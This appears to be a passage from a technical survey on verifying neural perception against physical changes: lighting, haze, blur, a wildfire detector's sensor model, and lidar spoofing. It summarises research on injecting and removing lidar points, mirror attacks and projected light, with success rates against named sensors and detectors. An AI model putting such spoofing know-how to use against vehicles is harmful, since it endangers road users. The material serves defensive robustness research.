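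Gamma, which raises each value to a power γ, does need an approximation. For a pixel of brightness 0.2, the result falls along a curve from 0.276 to 0.145 as γ rises from 0.8 to 1.2. A straight line between the two ends bounds the curve from above, with a gap of at most about 0.011, or under three steps on the 8-bit scale. A parallel line that touches the curve from below gives the lower bound. Halving the range of γ cuts the gap to about a quarter. Semantify-NN can accept a function like this because it requires only linear bounds for each function in the added layers. Verifiers now handle many such functions. Ladner and colleagues list trigonometric functions and sigmoids among those that α,β-CROWN can bound.

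A camera's gamma curve also affects the simpler models. In the earlier example, a cloud halves the light on a sign, which after the gamma curve multiplies every pixel in the finished image by 0.73. This is a contrast change with a = 0.73 and b = 0, so the layer stays exact.

Haze behaves differently, because the air mixes light before the camera applies its gamma curve. Suppose the dark red patch from the same example has a linear brightness of 0.05 and the haze has a linear brightness of 0.80. If the haze replaces a fifth of the light, the patch's linear brightness rises to 0.20 and its value in the finished image rises to 0.48. Applying the haze formula to the finished pixels, with e = 0.2, gives only 0.39, which is 24 steps too dark. Raising e for the whole image doesn't fix this, because the dark patch would need e = 0.35, while a mid-grey area with a linear brightness of 0.40 would need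 e = 0.23. The haze layer therefore belongs before the gamma curve, and the verifier has to bound the curve as well.

### Uneven light

Sunlight from one side may make the left of a sign brighter than the right. A bias field models this by multiplying each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image. The term comes from magnetic resonance imaging, where the scanner makes some areas of an image slightly brighter than others, as *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020) explains. That paper builds the field by interpolating smoothly between a few control points, then searches for fields that mislead a network and trains the network on them.

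A verifier can use a field of the form

> x′ = x · (1 + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … ),

where each φ is a fixed smooth pattern, such as a steady slope from left to right, and the coefficients c are the transformation parameters. At any one pixel, x and all the φ values are known numbers, so x′ is linear in the coefficients and an added layer reproduces it exactly. Suppose the only pattern runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. With c₁ = −0.2, the left edge becomes 20% brighter and the right edge 20% darker.

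*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes a bias field benchmark that places a layer with 16 inputs before a CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers. The specification is an L∞ ball of radius 0.06 around those 16 inputs, which limits physical coefficients instead of pixels. Each image has a time limit of five minutes. Sixteen parameters are already too many for simple input splitting, since halving each range produces 65,536 pieces.

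Attackers can also use light, by casting a shadow on a sign, projecting a pattern onto it or reflecting sunlight at it. A shadow over the whole sign is a contrast change, which a verifier can handle with a single factor. A shadow over part of the sign has a sharp edge, which a smooth bias field can't represent. For a known edge, the formula x′ = x · (1 − s · m), with m equal to 1 in the shadow and 0 outside it, is linear in the shadow's strength s. If the attacker chooses where the edge falls, its position becomes a geometric parameter. A patch certificate covers a projected pattern or a bright reflection only if the added light stays within the certified region. If a pattern covers the whole sign, each pixel can vary almost independently between its normal value and a brighter one limited by the projector's power, as in half of an L∞ ball. A 3,000-lumen projector with all its light aimed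 at a stop sign 76 cm across adds roughly 6,000 lux, which is about 6% of bright sunlight but at night can exceed all the other light on the sign.

### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The grid of weights is called a kernel, and the operation is a convolution. The kernel is a disc of equal weights for an out-of-focus lens and a line for a camera that moves during the exposure.

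A verifier can search a range of blur only if the kernel's weights depend on a parameter. DeepCert uses a bell-shaped kernel whose width is the parameter, but the weights aren't linear in the width. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, keep the width fixed and vary the strength. Their parameter z runs from 0, where the kernel leaves the image unchanged, to 1, where it applies the full blur. For diagonal motion over three pixels, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3, its two neighbours on the diagonal each have weight z/3, and the other six weights are 0.

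Each weight in the blur kernel is linear in z, so each blurred pixel is too. The program convolves the photograph once with the constant parts of the kernel weights and once with the parts that multiply z. The first convolution gives the new layer's constant terms, and the second gives its weights. This involves no approximation, and the verifier has to search over only one variable, z.

Even a large network can be verified when the perturbation has only one variable. Brückner and Lomuscio trained a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and selected 50 photographs that it labelled correctly. They tested each photograph with 120 combinations of kernel type, size and maximum strength. The verifier found a proof or a counterexample in all 6,000 cases, within a limit of half an hour each. The table shows for how many of the 50 photographs it proved robustness up to the maximum strength.

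| Kernel size | Box blur | Sharpening | Horizontal motion | Diagonal motion (45°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 32 | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| 5 × 5 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 26 |
| 7 × 7 | 14 | 40 | 24 | 21 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 40 | 19 | 17 |

Box blur is the closest of these kernels to defocus because it gives all the pixels in a square equal weight. The same method would also work for a disc-shaped kernel. The larger kernels blur such small photographs severely, since nine pixels are more than a quarter of the image's width.

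For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio rebuilt an earlier method that covers every possible blur kernel of a given size. It lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels. Even with 3 × 3 kernels, it found counterexamples for all 50 of the same photographs. Many of those counterexamples probably don't correspond to any real blur, because one pixel can take the darkest value in its neighbourhood while the next pixel takes the brightest value in its own.

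The physical meaning of the strength z is less obvious than that of the width. With a nine-pixel motion kernel and z = 0.5, the centre weight is 0.56 and the other eight are 0.06 each. This describes a camera that rests for half the exposure and shakes across nine pixels for the other half. A steady movement across five pixels would give five equal weights of 0.2. A proof up to full strength for the nine-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover steady movements of every shorter length. One could cover more of them by blending each kernel with the next size up and proving each range of blends separately, since these blends are still linear.

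Each proof also fixes the direction of motion. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, cover a range of directions by letting the weights vary separately. They mark every position in the kernel that a line would cross as it turns, for example from 0° to 45°, and give each marked weight its own variable. They also let every pixel change by up to 0.04 to represent noise. (*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026) also moves from independent pixel changes to coordinated ones such as filtering.)

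For horizontal motion blur across five networks, α,β-CROWN proved 169 of 300 cases with a fixed kernel, 135 with free weights and 50 with free weights plus noise. Counterexamples rose from 73 to 120 and then to 206. The noise accounts for most of the lost proofs. Its L∞ radius of 0.04 is about ten 8-bit steps, more than the 8/255 that is usually considered large. Networks that fail in such a ball would fail even without blur.

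Free weights also allow changes other than blur. The weights of a real kernel add up to 1, because blur spreads light without creating any. In the paper's example for directions from 0° to 45°, eleven weights each range from 0 to 0.2, so their sum can reach 2.2 and make the picture more than twice as bright. A linear constraint requiring the weights to add up to 1 would exclude such images. Duong and colleagues show that many of their counterexamples look similar to the original photographs, so the errors are genuine, but it is less clear how many of them a shaking camera would cause.

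The table shows which of these changes a layer can reproduce exactly. "Exact" means that the layer computes the stated formula without error, but the verifier may still need approximations inside the network.

| Change | Parameters | Added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 2 | exact |
| Uniform haze | 1 | exact |
| Hue, saturation or lightness | 1 each | exact, using ReLUs |
| Bias field | 16 in the benchmark | exact |
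| Strength of a fixed blur kernel | 1 | exact |
| Gamma | 1 | needs bounds on a curve |
| Width of a bell-shaped blur | 1 | needs an approximation |

### A manufacturer's blur function

The blur kernels so far are textbook shapes. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verifies a wildfire detector against a model of the blur in its actual sensor. The project is a collaboration between the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company. The detector looks for new fires in infrared images taken from an aircraft. One network picks out suspicious spots. A second network, with 92,481 parameters, then compares two crops of 25 × 25 pixels, one from before the suspected fire and one from the current frame. The detector raises an alert if the second network's score exceeds a threshold τ.

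From far away, a new fire appears smaller than a pixel, and the sensor's optics determine how the fire's light spreads over the neighbouring pixels. Sensors of the same model differ slightly because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplied a function that takes the fire's position within the central pixel (x and y) and a blur parameter σ, and returns the share of the light that falls on each pixel of a 5 × 5 patch. Laboratory measurements confirmed that the function's error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Multiplying the patch by the fire's intensity I gives the signal the sensor records.

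This function is the output of a nonlinear simulation, which current verifiers can't process. The researchers therefore trained a second, smaller network to imitate it:

1. Choose many combinations of x, y, σ and I, and compute the correct 5 × 5 patch for each with the manufacturer's function.
2. Train a network with 18,521 parameters to produce the same 25 values from the same four inputs. Its errors on both the training examples and a separate validation set were below the sensor's noise floor.
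3. Add a fixed layer that inserts the patch into the centre of a real background image.
4. Connect the result to the detector, and ask the verifier whether the score stays at or above τ for every allowed combination of the four inputs.

The position could vary by half a pixel in each direction. The ranges for σ and I are confidential. α,β-CROWN ran on one graphics processor for up to four hours per background image.

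| Outcome | Images | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27.3% | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Counterexample | 212 | 10.5% | 44 seconds |
| Timed out | 1,251 | 62.2% | 4 hours (the limit) |

The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 in its description of the set-up but 2,011 in its results section. The counts for the three outcomes add up to 2,011. The paper's average time of 2,188 seconds per query is also based on 2,011, since it is the total time for the 760 settled cases divided by that number. This average counts each timeout as taking no time. Counting each as four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours.

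The same study also checked a simpler property, that a stronger fire shouldn't lower the detector's score. Here the added layer is exact. Its single input s multiplies a fixed fire pattern, and the background image is the constant term. The property requires the score to be at least as high for every s between 1 and 2 as it is at s = 1. The verifier settled each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes, proving the property in 1,134 (56.4%) and finding a counterexample in 877 (43.6%). In each counterexample, a stronger fire gets a lower score than the original one, but the detector doesn't necessarily miss it, because the lower score may still be above τ.

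The detector was the same in both experiments, so the difference in difficulty comes from the specifications. One has a single parameter and a linear layer, while the other has four parameters and a further network whose ReLUs the verifier must also bound. Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to choose what to add to the training data. The proofs apply to the imitation network, which the researchers checked only at sampled inputs but plan to verify as well.

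### Generators learned from pictures

For some changes, nobody has a formula or a simulator to imitate. The shadows of a tree, raindrops on a windscreen and the tyre marks on a runway vary in too many ways. A generative model can learn such variation from examples. It takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces an altered photograph g(x, z). Different codes might give light rain, heavy rain or drops in different places. The perturbation set is then

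> all images g(x, z) with z in a chosen region,

for instance all codes within a distance r of zero. Since the generator is a neural network, it can stand in front of the perception network just like the layer for haze, and the verifier searches over z.

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train such generators on pairs of images that show the same scene before and after a change, such as a room under two different lights. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, apply a similar idea to an aircraft taxiing on a runway. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading as well as a latent code, and produces the image that the camera might record. The code stands for differences in the runway's appearance that position and heading don't explain. The specification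 can then require safe steering at every position, as in the work that models the camera with formulas. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, focus on verifying networks against sets of this type. (LVM stands for latent variable model.)

A proof over the latent space covers every image that the generator produces from the chosen codes, including codes that never occurred in training, but it doesn't cover kinds of rain that the generator never learned to produce. The set of images can also be too large. If a code turns a "30" into an "80", the specification requires the wrong answer for that image, as the large L2 ball did.

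Choosing the region is harder than choosing a range of haze, because latent codes have no units. Many generators are trained so that their codes follow a standard normal distribution. With two latent numbers, a radius of 3.0 contains 99% of randomly drawn codes, and with 16 numbers the radius must be 5.7. But a region that contains 99% of codes doesn't necessarily cover 99% of rainy days. A limit such as "rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour" is possible only if the generator takes rainfall as a separate input and responds to it correctly.

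Scale is also an obstacle. The imitation network in *veriFIRE* has four small layers and generates only 25 pixels, yet most of the verification queries timed out. A generator for a whole road scene must be far larger, and the verifier must compute bounds through all of it before reaching the network being verified.

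## Lidar spoofing and the verification of point-cloud networks

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses. A pulse from another source can change the measured distance if it reaches the sensor at the wrong moment, which can make a car appear on an empty road or hide a real one. Researchers have measured how much such pulses can alter the output of commercial sensors. Existing certificates for networks that process lidar data cover much smaller changes.

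### From pulse delay to point

If a pulse returns after a time t, the object that reflected it is at distance

> d = c · t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The division by 2 is there because the light travels out and back. A delay of 100 nanoseconds therefore means 15 metres, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm.

The lidar fires in a known pattern of directions. Each direction has an azimuth θ (the horizontal angle) and an elevation φ (the vertical angle), so a distance r gives a point in space:

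> x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ.

For example, an echo after 133 nanoseconds at azimuth 30° and elevation −2° becomes the point (17.3, 10.0, −0.7) in metres. The sensor usually adds the echo's strength as a fourth number. A direction without an echo, such as open sky, gives no point. The points from one sweep form a point cloud.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) models the lidar behind a large public driving dataset as a grid of 2,651 azimuths and 64 elevations, or 169,664 directions, swept ten times a second. Neighbouring azimuths are 4.7 cm apart at 20 metres, so a car 1.8 metres wide spans about 38 of them at that distance and about 15 at 50 metres.

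### Why a norm ball fits badly

A cloud of n points is a list of 3n coordinates. An L∞ ball of radius 5 cm around it covers ranging errors of a few centimetres, but every cloud in the ball has n points. False or lost points change the length of the list, and the L∞ norm can't compare lists of different lengths.

Some distances between point clouds allow for added points. The Hausdorff distance, for example, is the largest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. If a cloud gains a single point 10 metres from all its existing points, the new cloud is 10 metres from the original. But a ball of that radius also contains clouds in which every car has moved by 10 metres.

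The ball also has the wrong shape. A false delay moves a point only along its beam, and *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) builds this constraint into its model of spoofing. A delay of 100 nanoseconds moves the point by 300 times the ball's radius, yet the ball allows sideways shifts that no change in timing could cause.

Finally, points in a ball move independently, but an attacker can make false points line up. Giving every beam in a sector the same delay, for example, creates a curved wall whose position depends on a single number, and detectors look for shapes like this. Limiting the number of changed points, as an L0 ball does, is a better start, and some certificates for point clouds do this.

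### How false returns arise

In an injection attack, the attacker sends a pulse that reaches the lidar shortly after the lidar fires, and the lidar registers the pulse as an echo. It records a point in the direction it was measuring, at a distance set by the pulse's arrival time. To produce a chosen shape, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire in each direction.

Removing an object doesn't require that prediction. A rapid stream of strong pulses drowns out the true echoes, so the sensor places each point at a random distance along its beam, or discards it because the distance is too short or too long. The remaining points are scattered and no longer trace the object's outline.

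An attacker can also use a mirror, rather than a laser, to hide objects from a lidar or add phantom points. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) explains that a mirror can deflect a beam so that it never returns, which hides whatever is behind the mirror. It can also send the beam to a second object and back along the same path. The lidar calculates positions as if the beam had travelled in a straight line, so if the mirror is 8 metres away and the second object is 5 metres from the mirror, it records a point 13 metres away in the original direction. In tests with an experimental vehicle, such phantom points caused the driving software to brake for obstacles that weren't there.

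### Measurements on nine sensors

Early spoofing experiments nearly all used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports at most 200 stable false points on it. By 2023, Sato and colleagues had injected more than 6,000 using better optics and electronics. They also studied eight other lidars, including six newer models. Most of the newer ones randomise the time between pulses, but the Hesai XT32 instead marks its pulses so that it can recognise them, a method called pulse fingerprinting. The table shows the results for seven of the nine lidars. The last column gives the share of genuine points that the attack removed within the part of the scan it reached.

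| Lidar | Protection | False points | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72.2% |
| OS1-32 | random timing | 28 | 28 | 43.8% |
| Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 24.8% |
| Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 79.9% |
| L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 | 91.3% |
| XT32 | fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2.1% |

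The low figures for the OS1-32 are weak evidence about its timing, because it uses an unusual wavelength and the researchers had no laser to match it. The share for the Helios is low mainly because its vertical field of view is very wide and the attack covered only the middle.

The false points on the newer sensors landed at random distances. The researchers could place points in a shape of their choosing, such as a car or a person, only on the VLP-16. Each point was off by about 10 cm, and the whole shape jumped by about 35 cm between frames. The VLP-32c fires two beams at once, so each false point on it appears with a second one at the same distance.

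### Attacks on moving vehicles

Those tests took place within 10 metres of a stationary lidar. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried to hide a pedestrian beside the lane by attacking lidars on a car that approached at up to 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, by the car's distance from the pedestrian. The AT128 uses fingerprinting.

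| Distance | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

The detector missed the pedestrian at 20 to 30 metres in 97% of cases at 10 km/h, and about as often at 60 km/h. That distance matters because a car needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting the driver's or computer's reaction time.

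The AT128 results are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that range, though its effect is clear beyond 40 metres.

Injection at 60 km/h worked against the unprotected VLP-32c. The number of false points averaged 248 at 50 to 60 metres, peaked at 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres, and fell to 410 within 10 metres.

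Sato and colleagues then tested a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack removed the car's points from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it, at a speed kept to 5 km/h or less for safety. In another test, an attack made the vehicle stop for a wall that wasn't there. Both tests show what can happen with an unprotected sensor, the VLP-32c. They didn't cover the proprietary systems in commercial robotaxis, which may have their own defences.

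In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) caution that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the vehicle. They judge that false objects closer than 5 metres are still difficult to create on modern sensors. But a false car further away may be enough if the software predicts that it will cross the vehicle's path.

### What detectors and localisation make of it

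*ATLAS* simulates these attacks on recorded drives and runs nine detectors on the results. For injection, Zhang and colleagues insert up to 1,000 points copied from real vehicles. For removal, they delete points in a sector aimed at a vehicle. Following the removal rates in the 2025 driving study, they delete all the points in a sector 20° wide, but only 90% in one 60° wide. The accuracy score in the table is measured on clean scans, on a scale of 0 to 100.

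| Detector | Accuracy score | False vehicle reported | Vehicle missed, all points gone | Vehicle missed, 90% gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (one scan) | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (one scan and camera) | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF (eight scans) | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT (32 scans) | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors handled missing points better but were easier to fool with false ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training trick, which pastes objects from one scan into another without checking whether a lidar could have detected them there. The trick would train the network to classify a car-shaped group of points as a car even when it blocks nothing behind it. Their evidence is indirect, since they didn't retrain a detector without the trick.

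The last two columns show how much a few surviving points are worth. With a tenth of the points left, PTT found half of the vehicles. The camera in LoGoNet, on the other hand, made no difference once the points had all gone, although the vehicle was still in plain view in the image. (The rates count every miss, including vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway, and nobody has yet checked the rankings against real spoofing equipment.)

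Vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves, by aligning each scan with a map or with earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on three alignment programs on a real vehicle. Removal caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and injection caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. An error of 0.29 metres is enough to touch the lane line on a local road. The errors were large partly because the researchers chose the attacker's position carefully. In simulation, removal caused an average error of 14.1 metres from the chosen position, compared with 1.1 metres from a random one. The researchers also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres and gave the vehicle no other sensor to fall back on.

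*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving false shapes can mislead scan-alignment programs even in places with many walls and corners. Such places had seemed safe because the unaltered part of the scan was enough for alignment. The paper also describes a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of the vehicle's motion with that of its inertial sensors, which light can't affect. This defence detected the errors with over 90% accuracy.

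### Defences in the sensor

Manufacturers introduced random timing and fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Both also make spoofing harder.

Random timing prevents attackers from predicting the next pulse, so the shape they plan to inject smears out along the beams. Sato and colleagues simulated this for five detectors trained on the same data. Without randomisation, the detectors detected an injected car in 80% to 100% of cases. With the randomisation of five real sensors, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. But the protection depended heavily on the training data. One detector, PointPillars, detected the injected car in 100% of cases at every level of randomisation when trained on the nuScenes dataset.

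These simulations may also overstate the protection. The Helios varies its timing with a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, which is 0.75 metres by the paper's formula, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The spreads for the other sensors look doubled too.

Randomizing when the lidar fires does little against removal, because a stream of pulses drowns out the echo whatever the timing. Fingerprinting was more promising. The XT32 sends each measurement as a pair of pulses with a varying gap and rejects echoes with the wrong gap, which in 2023 limited removal to 2.1% of the points. In 2025, an attack concentrated its pulses on the moments when the lidar was scanning the target. Within a window 20° wide and 16° high, it removed 96% of the points on the XT32 and 100% on the AT128, because the pulses were so dense that some pair nearly always had the right gap. When the researchers widened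 the window to 60°, the share removed fell to 38% on the XT32 but only to 90% on the AT128.

A longer code would be harder to match, but it needs more laser light per measurement, and eye safety limits how much a lidar may emit. Spreading the same light over more pulses shortens the sensor's range.

Another defence uses the full record of how incoming light varies over time, from which most lidars keep only the strongest peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that the true echo is often still in that record. Many lidars take several measurements at once. An outside pulse looks the same in all of them, while true echoes arrive at different times from different objects. A network trained on this difference recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73%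 when it was driving. The defence needs access to the full record, and its network would need its own robustness proof.

### Certificates for point clouds

Many point-cloud classifiers follow the PointNet design. The same small network computes a list of features for each point separately. The classifier then keeps only the largest value of each feature over all points, a step called max pooling, and a second network turns these values into a label. The label therefore doesn't depend on the order of the points.

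Under bounded displacement, each of n points can move by up to ε in each coordinate. The verifier bounds every point's features, then bounds the maximum of each feature across the points. If a feature lies in [0.6, 0.8] for one point, [0.5, 0.9] for a second and [0.1, 0.2] for a third, the pooled value lies in [0.6, 0.9]. Linear bounds are tighter than intervals, but they need a good enclosure of the maximum.

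*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presents 3DCertify, a verifier that covers rotations and deformations such as twisting, where each point turns by an angle proportional to its height. These are simpler than image rotations because they need no interpolation, so each coordinate of a point is a smooth function of the angle. 3DCertify approximates each function by a straight line through the middle of the range and adds a bound on the error. For a point 1 metre from the axis, the error is at most 4 mm for angles within 5° of the middle but could reach 55 cm for angles within 60°, so wide ranges need to be split into narrower ones. The paper reports certificates for 95.7% of its point clouds under rotations of up to 60° either way. Each cloud shows a single object, and the transformations remove no points.

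*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) allows points to appear, vanish or move any distance, as long as no more than r of them do. It draws many random samples of k points from the cloud, classifies each sample and takes a vote. If the attacker adds r points to a cloud of n, the share of samples that contain no false point is about

> (n / (n + r))^k.

As long as the correct votes among these samples make up more than half of all votes, the label can't change. As in other forms of randomised smoothing, the guarantee holds with high probability.

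Systems that combine a camera with a lidar need a perturbation set that covers both inputs. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) certifies such systems when the vehicle ahead is rotated or shifted, which changes the image and the point cloud together. It adds random noise to both inputs, in different amounts, and takes a vote over the detector's outputs. It also divides the range of angles or distances into a fine grid. The certificate holds for every position between neighbouring grid points if the inputs change little enough between them for the guarantee from this random smoothing to cover the difference. In the CARLA driving simulator, the combined systems had certified results up to 48.39% higher than systems with one sensor. Both sensors work correctly throughout, so the set contains no case in which the lidar shows an empty road and the camera shows a car.

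### Certified changes and spoofed points

The voting formula can be compared directly with the measurements. According to Sato and colleagues, a car just ahead produces about 2,000 points. The first three rows of the table are calculated for samples of 16 points, assuming that at least 99% of the samples get the right label on the clean cloud. They ignore the error from counting a limited number of votes.

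| Change | Number of points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Certified: added points | 86 | 4% |
| Certified: moved points | 82 | 4% |
| Certified: deleted points | about 430 | 22% |
| Injected on the VLP-16 | 6,523 | more than three times the car's own points |
| Removed on the XT32 in 2023 | 113 | 2.1% of the affected area |
| Removed on the XT32 in 2025 | not given | 96% of the attacked window |

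Smaller samples raise the limit on added points, but the network then has to recognise a car from only a handful of points. Even single-point samples can't help once false points outnumber genuine ones, and on the VLP-16 there can be several times as many false points as genuine ones.

The 2023 result for the XT32 is an exception. If the attack affects 2.1% of the car's points, that is 42 of 2,000, which is within the certified range. The sensor's protection could have kept the number of false points low enough for the certified vote to tolerate them. The 2025 attack removed that possibility for this sensor, because the combined defence relied on a limit on the attacker's hardware that no longer held.

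### A perturbation set along the beams

The geometry of the sensor gives a more faithful set. Let u(i) be the direction of beam i, as a vector of length 1, and let A be a sector of the scan, for example 20° wide. Then a scan belongs to the set if

Every beam outside A keeps its original return, and every beam i inside A has either no return or one point at ρ · u(i), where ρ is between the lidar's shortest and longest range.

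The sector may point in any direction, and the distances within it are arbitrary. It is the lidar counterpart of an image patch, a bounded region in which the colours are arbitrary. The resulting set of perturbations covers injection, removal and mirrors, since all of them change the distance along a beam. The specification needs no model of the attacker's timing errors, because they only make some perturbations in the set harder to achieve. If the network also uses the strength of the echo, the set must let that value vary too. For a lidar that fires beams in pairs, one could tighten the set by requiring both beams to return the same false distance.

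On the *ATLAS* grid, a 20° sector contains 147 columns of 64 beams, or 9,408 distances. Each point's coordinates are linear in its distance ρ, so a layer placed before the network can compute them exactly, much as a similar layer does for haze.

None of the certificates described above covers this set for an attack of realistic size. A vote over random samples covers it only if the sector holds no more than a few per cent of the points. 3DCertify covers only transformations that keep every point, and *COMMIT* covers only the movement of real objects.

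For a small PointNet classifier, existing methods could bound the set by computing each feature's largest possible value along every attacked beam. Because any of these beams may return nothing, the lower bound on the pooled value comes only from the beams outside the sector. Suppose a feature's maximum over those outside beams is 0.3, its value at the car's rear was originally 0.7, and it could reach 0.9 somewhere along an attacked beam. The pooled value then lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Because the small network processes each point separately, splitting every distance into 100 pieces takes about 941,000 small calculations rather than 100^9,408. The bounds would ignore the links between features and might well be too loose to prove anything.

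Detectors are even harder to verify. PointPillars, for example, first sorts the points into vertical columns. When a point moving along its beam crosses into another column, its effect on the network changes abruptly, so the verifier has to treat each column as a separate case.

Better bounds can't solve the last problem. If the sector covers a parked car completely, the set contains a scan in which every beam that had hit the car shows the road behind it, which is also the correct scan of the same road without the car. A detector that reports the car on every scan in the set will therefore also report it on the empty road. The same argument works in reverse for a false car. No lidar detector that uses only the current scan can meet both specifications, however it was trained.

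The output condition therefore has to change. One option is "report the car or raise a warning", as in certified detection of patches. Sato and colleagues expect warnings to work against removal, because it leaves scattered points that look unlike any real scene. A flawless false car has no such unrealistic points to trigger a warning.

Another option is to let the detector use earlier scans. In *ATLAS*, with 98% of the points in a 40° sector removed, a version of CenterPoint that combines four scans missed about 47% of the targeted vehicles when only the newest scan was attacked and about 90% when all four were. Earlier scans therefore help at the start of an attack, but real attacks can last much longer than four scans. In an outdoor test on the XT32, a parked car stayed hidden in 98% of detections over 15 seconds, or about 150 scans at ten a second.

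A camera can still record the car throughout that time. A specification for a system that combines camera and lidar could hold the image fixed, let the lidar vary over the whole beam set and require the system to report the car. This removes the contradiction, because the image of the occupied road differs from that of the empty one. LoGoNet failed to find vehicles whose lidar points had all been removed, which suggests that current combined detectors would need different training to meet this specification.

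## From a proof about a sensor model to a claim about the world

A proof that a network reads a stop sign correctly in every modelled fog, or from every modelled camera position, applies to images that a formula produces. It applies to a real camera's images only if the formula also produces them, or produces images so close to them that the proof allows for the difference. A verifier can't check this because it works only with the formula, so someone has to measure how much the formula's images differ from the camera's.

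### The inclusion condition

Let Θ be the range of the transformation parameters and m(θ) the image that the sensor model computes for parameters θ. Let R be the set of all images that the real sensor could record of the same scene under the conditions in the specification. The proof transfers to the real sensor if

> R ⊆ { m(θ) + e : θ in Θ, every value of e between −δ and δ }

and the verifier has covered the whole set on the right. In words, every real image must have a modelled image that differs from it by at most δ at each pixel. The allowance δ is the residual term. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, state nearly the same condition for a single pair of images and call it the "necessary subset property".

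The three-pixel toy network shows what happens when the condition is false. It outputs "stop sign" when pixel 3 is brighter than pixel 2, and the photograph's pixel values are (0.50, 0.20, 0.90). Suppose that, in the sensor model, weaker light multiplies all three values by the same factor a, between 0.2 and 1. Pixel 3 then exceeds pixel 2 by 0.7a, which is at least 0.14, so the proof succeeds.

Now a pole casts a shadow on the third pixel alone, and the camera records (0.50, 0.20, 0.18). The network classifies this image as "speed limit". The proof is correct, but the image is outside the modelled set. The closest modelled image has a = 0.49 and differs from the recorded one by 0.26.

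The residual term allows pixel 3 to be δ darker than the model predicts and pixel 2 to be δ brighter, so the guaranteed lead falls to 0.14 − 2δ. The proof succeeds for any δ below 0.07, which is enough for ordinary sensor noise. With δ = 0.26, which is large enough to cover the shadow, the proof correctly fails.

The modelled set may also contain images that no camera would record. A proof over such a set is still valid, but a counterexample may be one of those images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, where they verified classifiers together with learned generators. Many generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, and the verifier encloses this curve between straight lines. If a counterexample exists only because the lines are loose, the verifier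 tightens them near that point and repeats the check. If the generator has produced an unrealistic image, a person has to inspect it and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

### Estimating the residual

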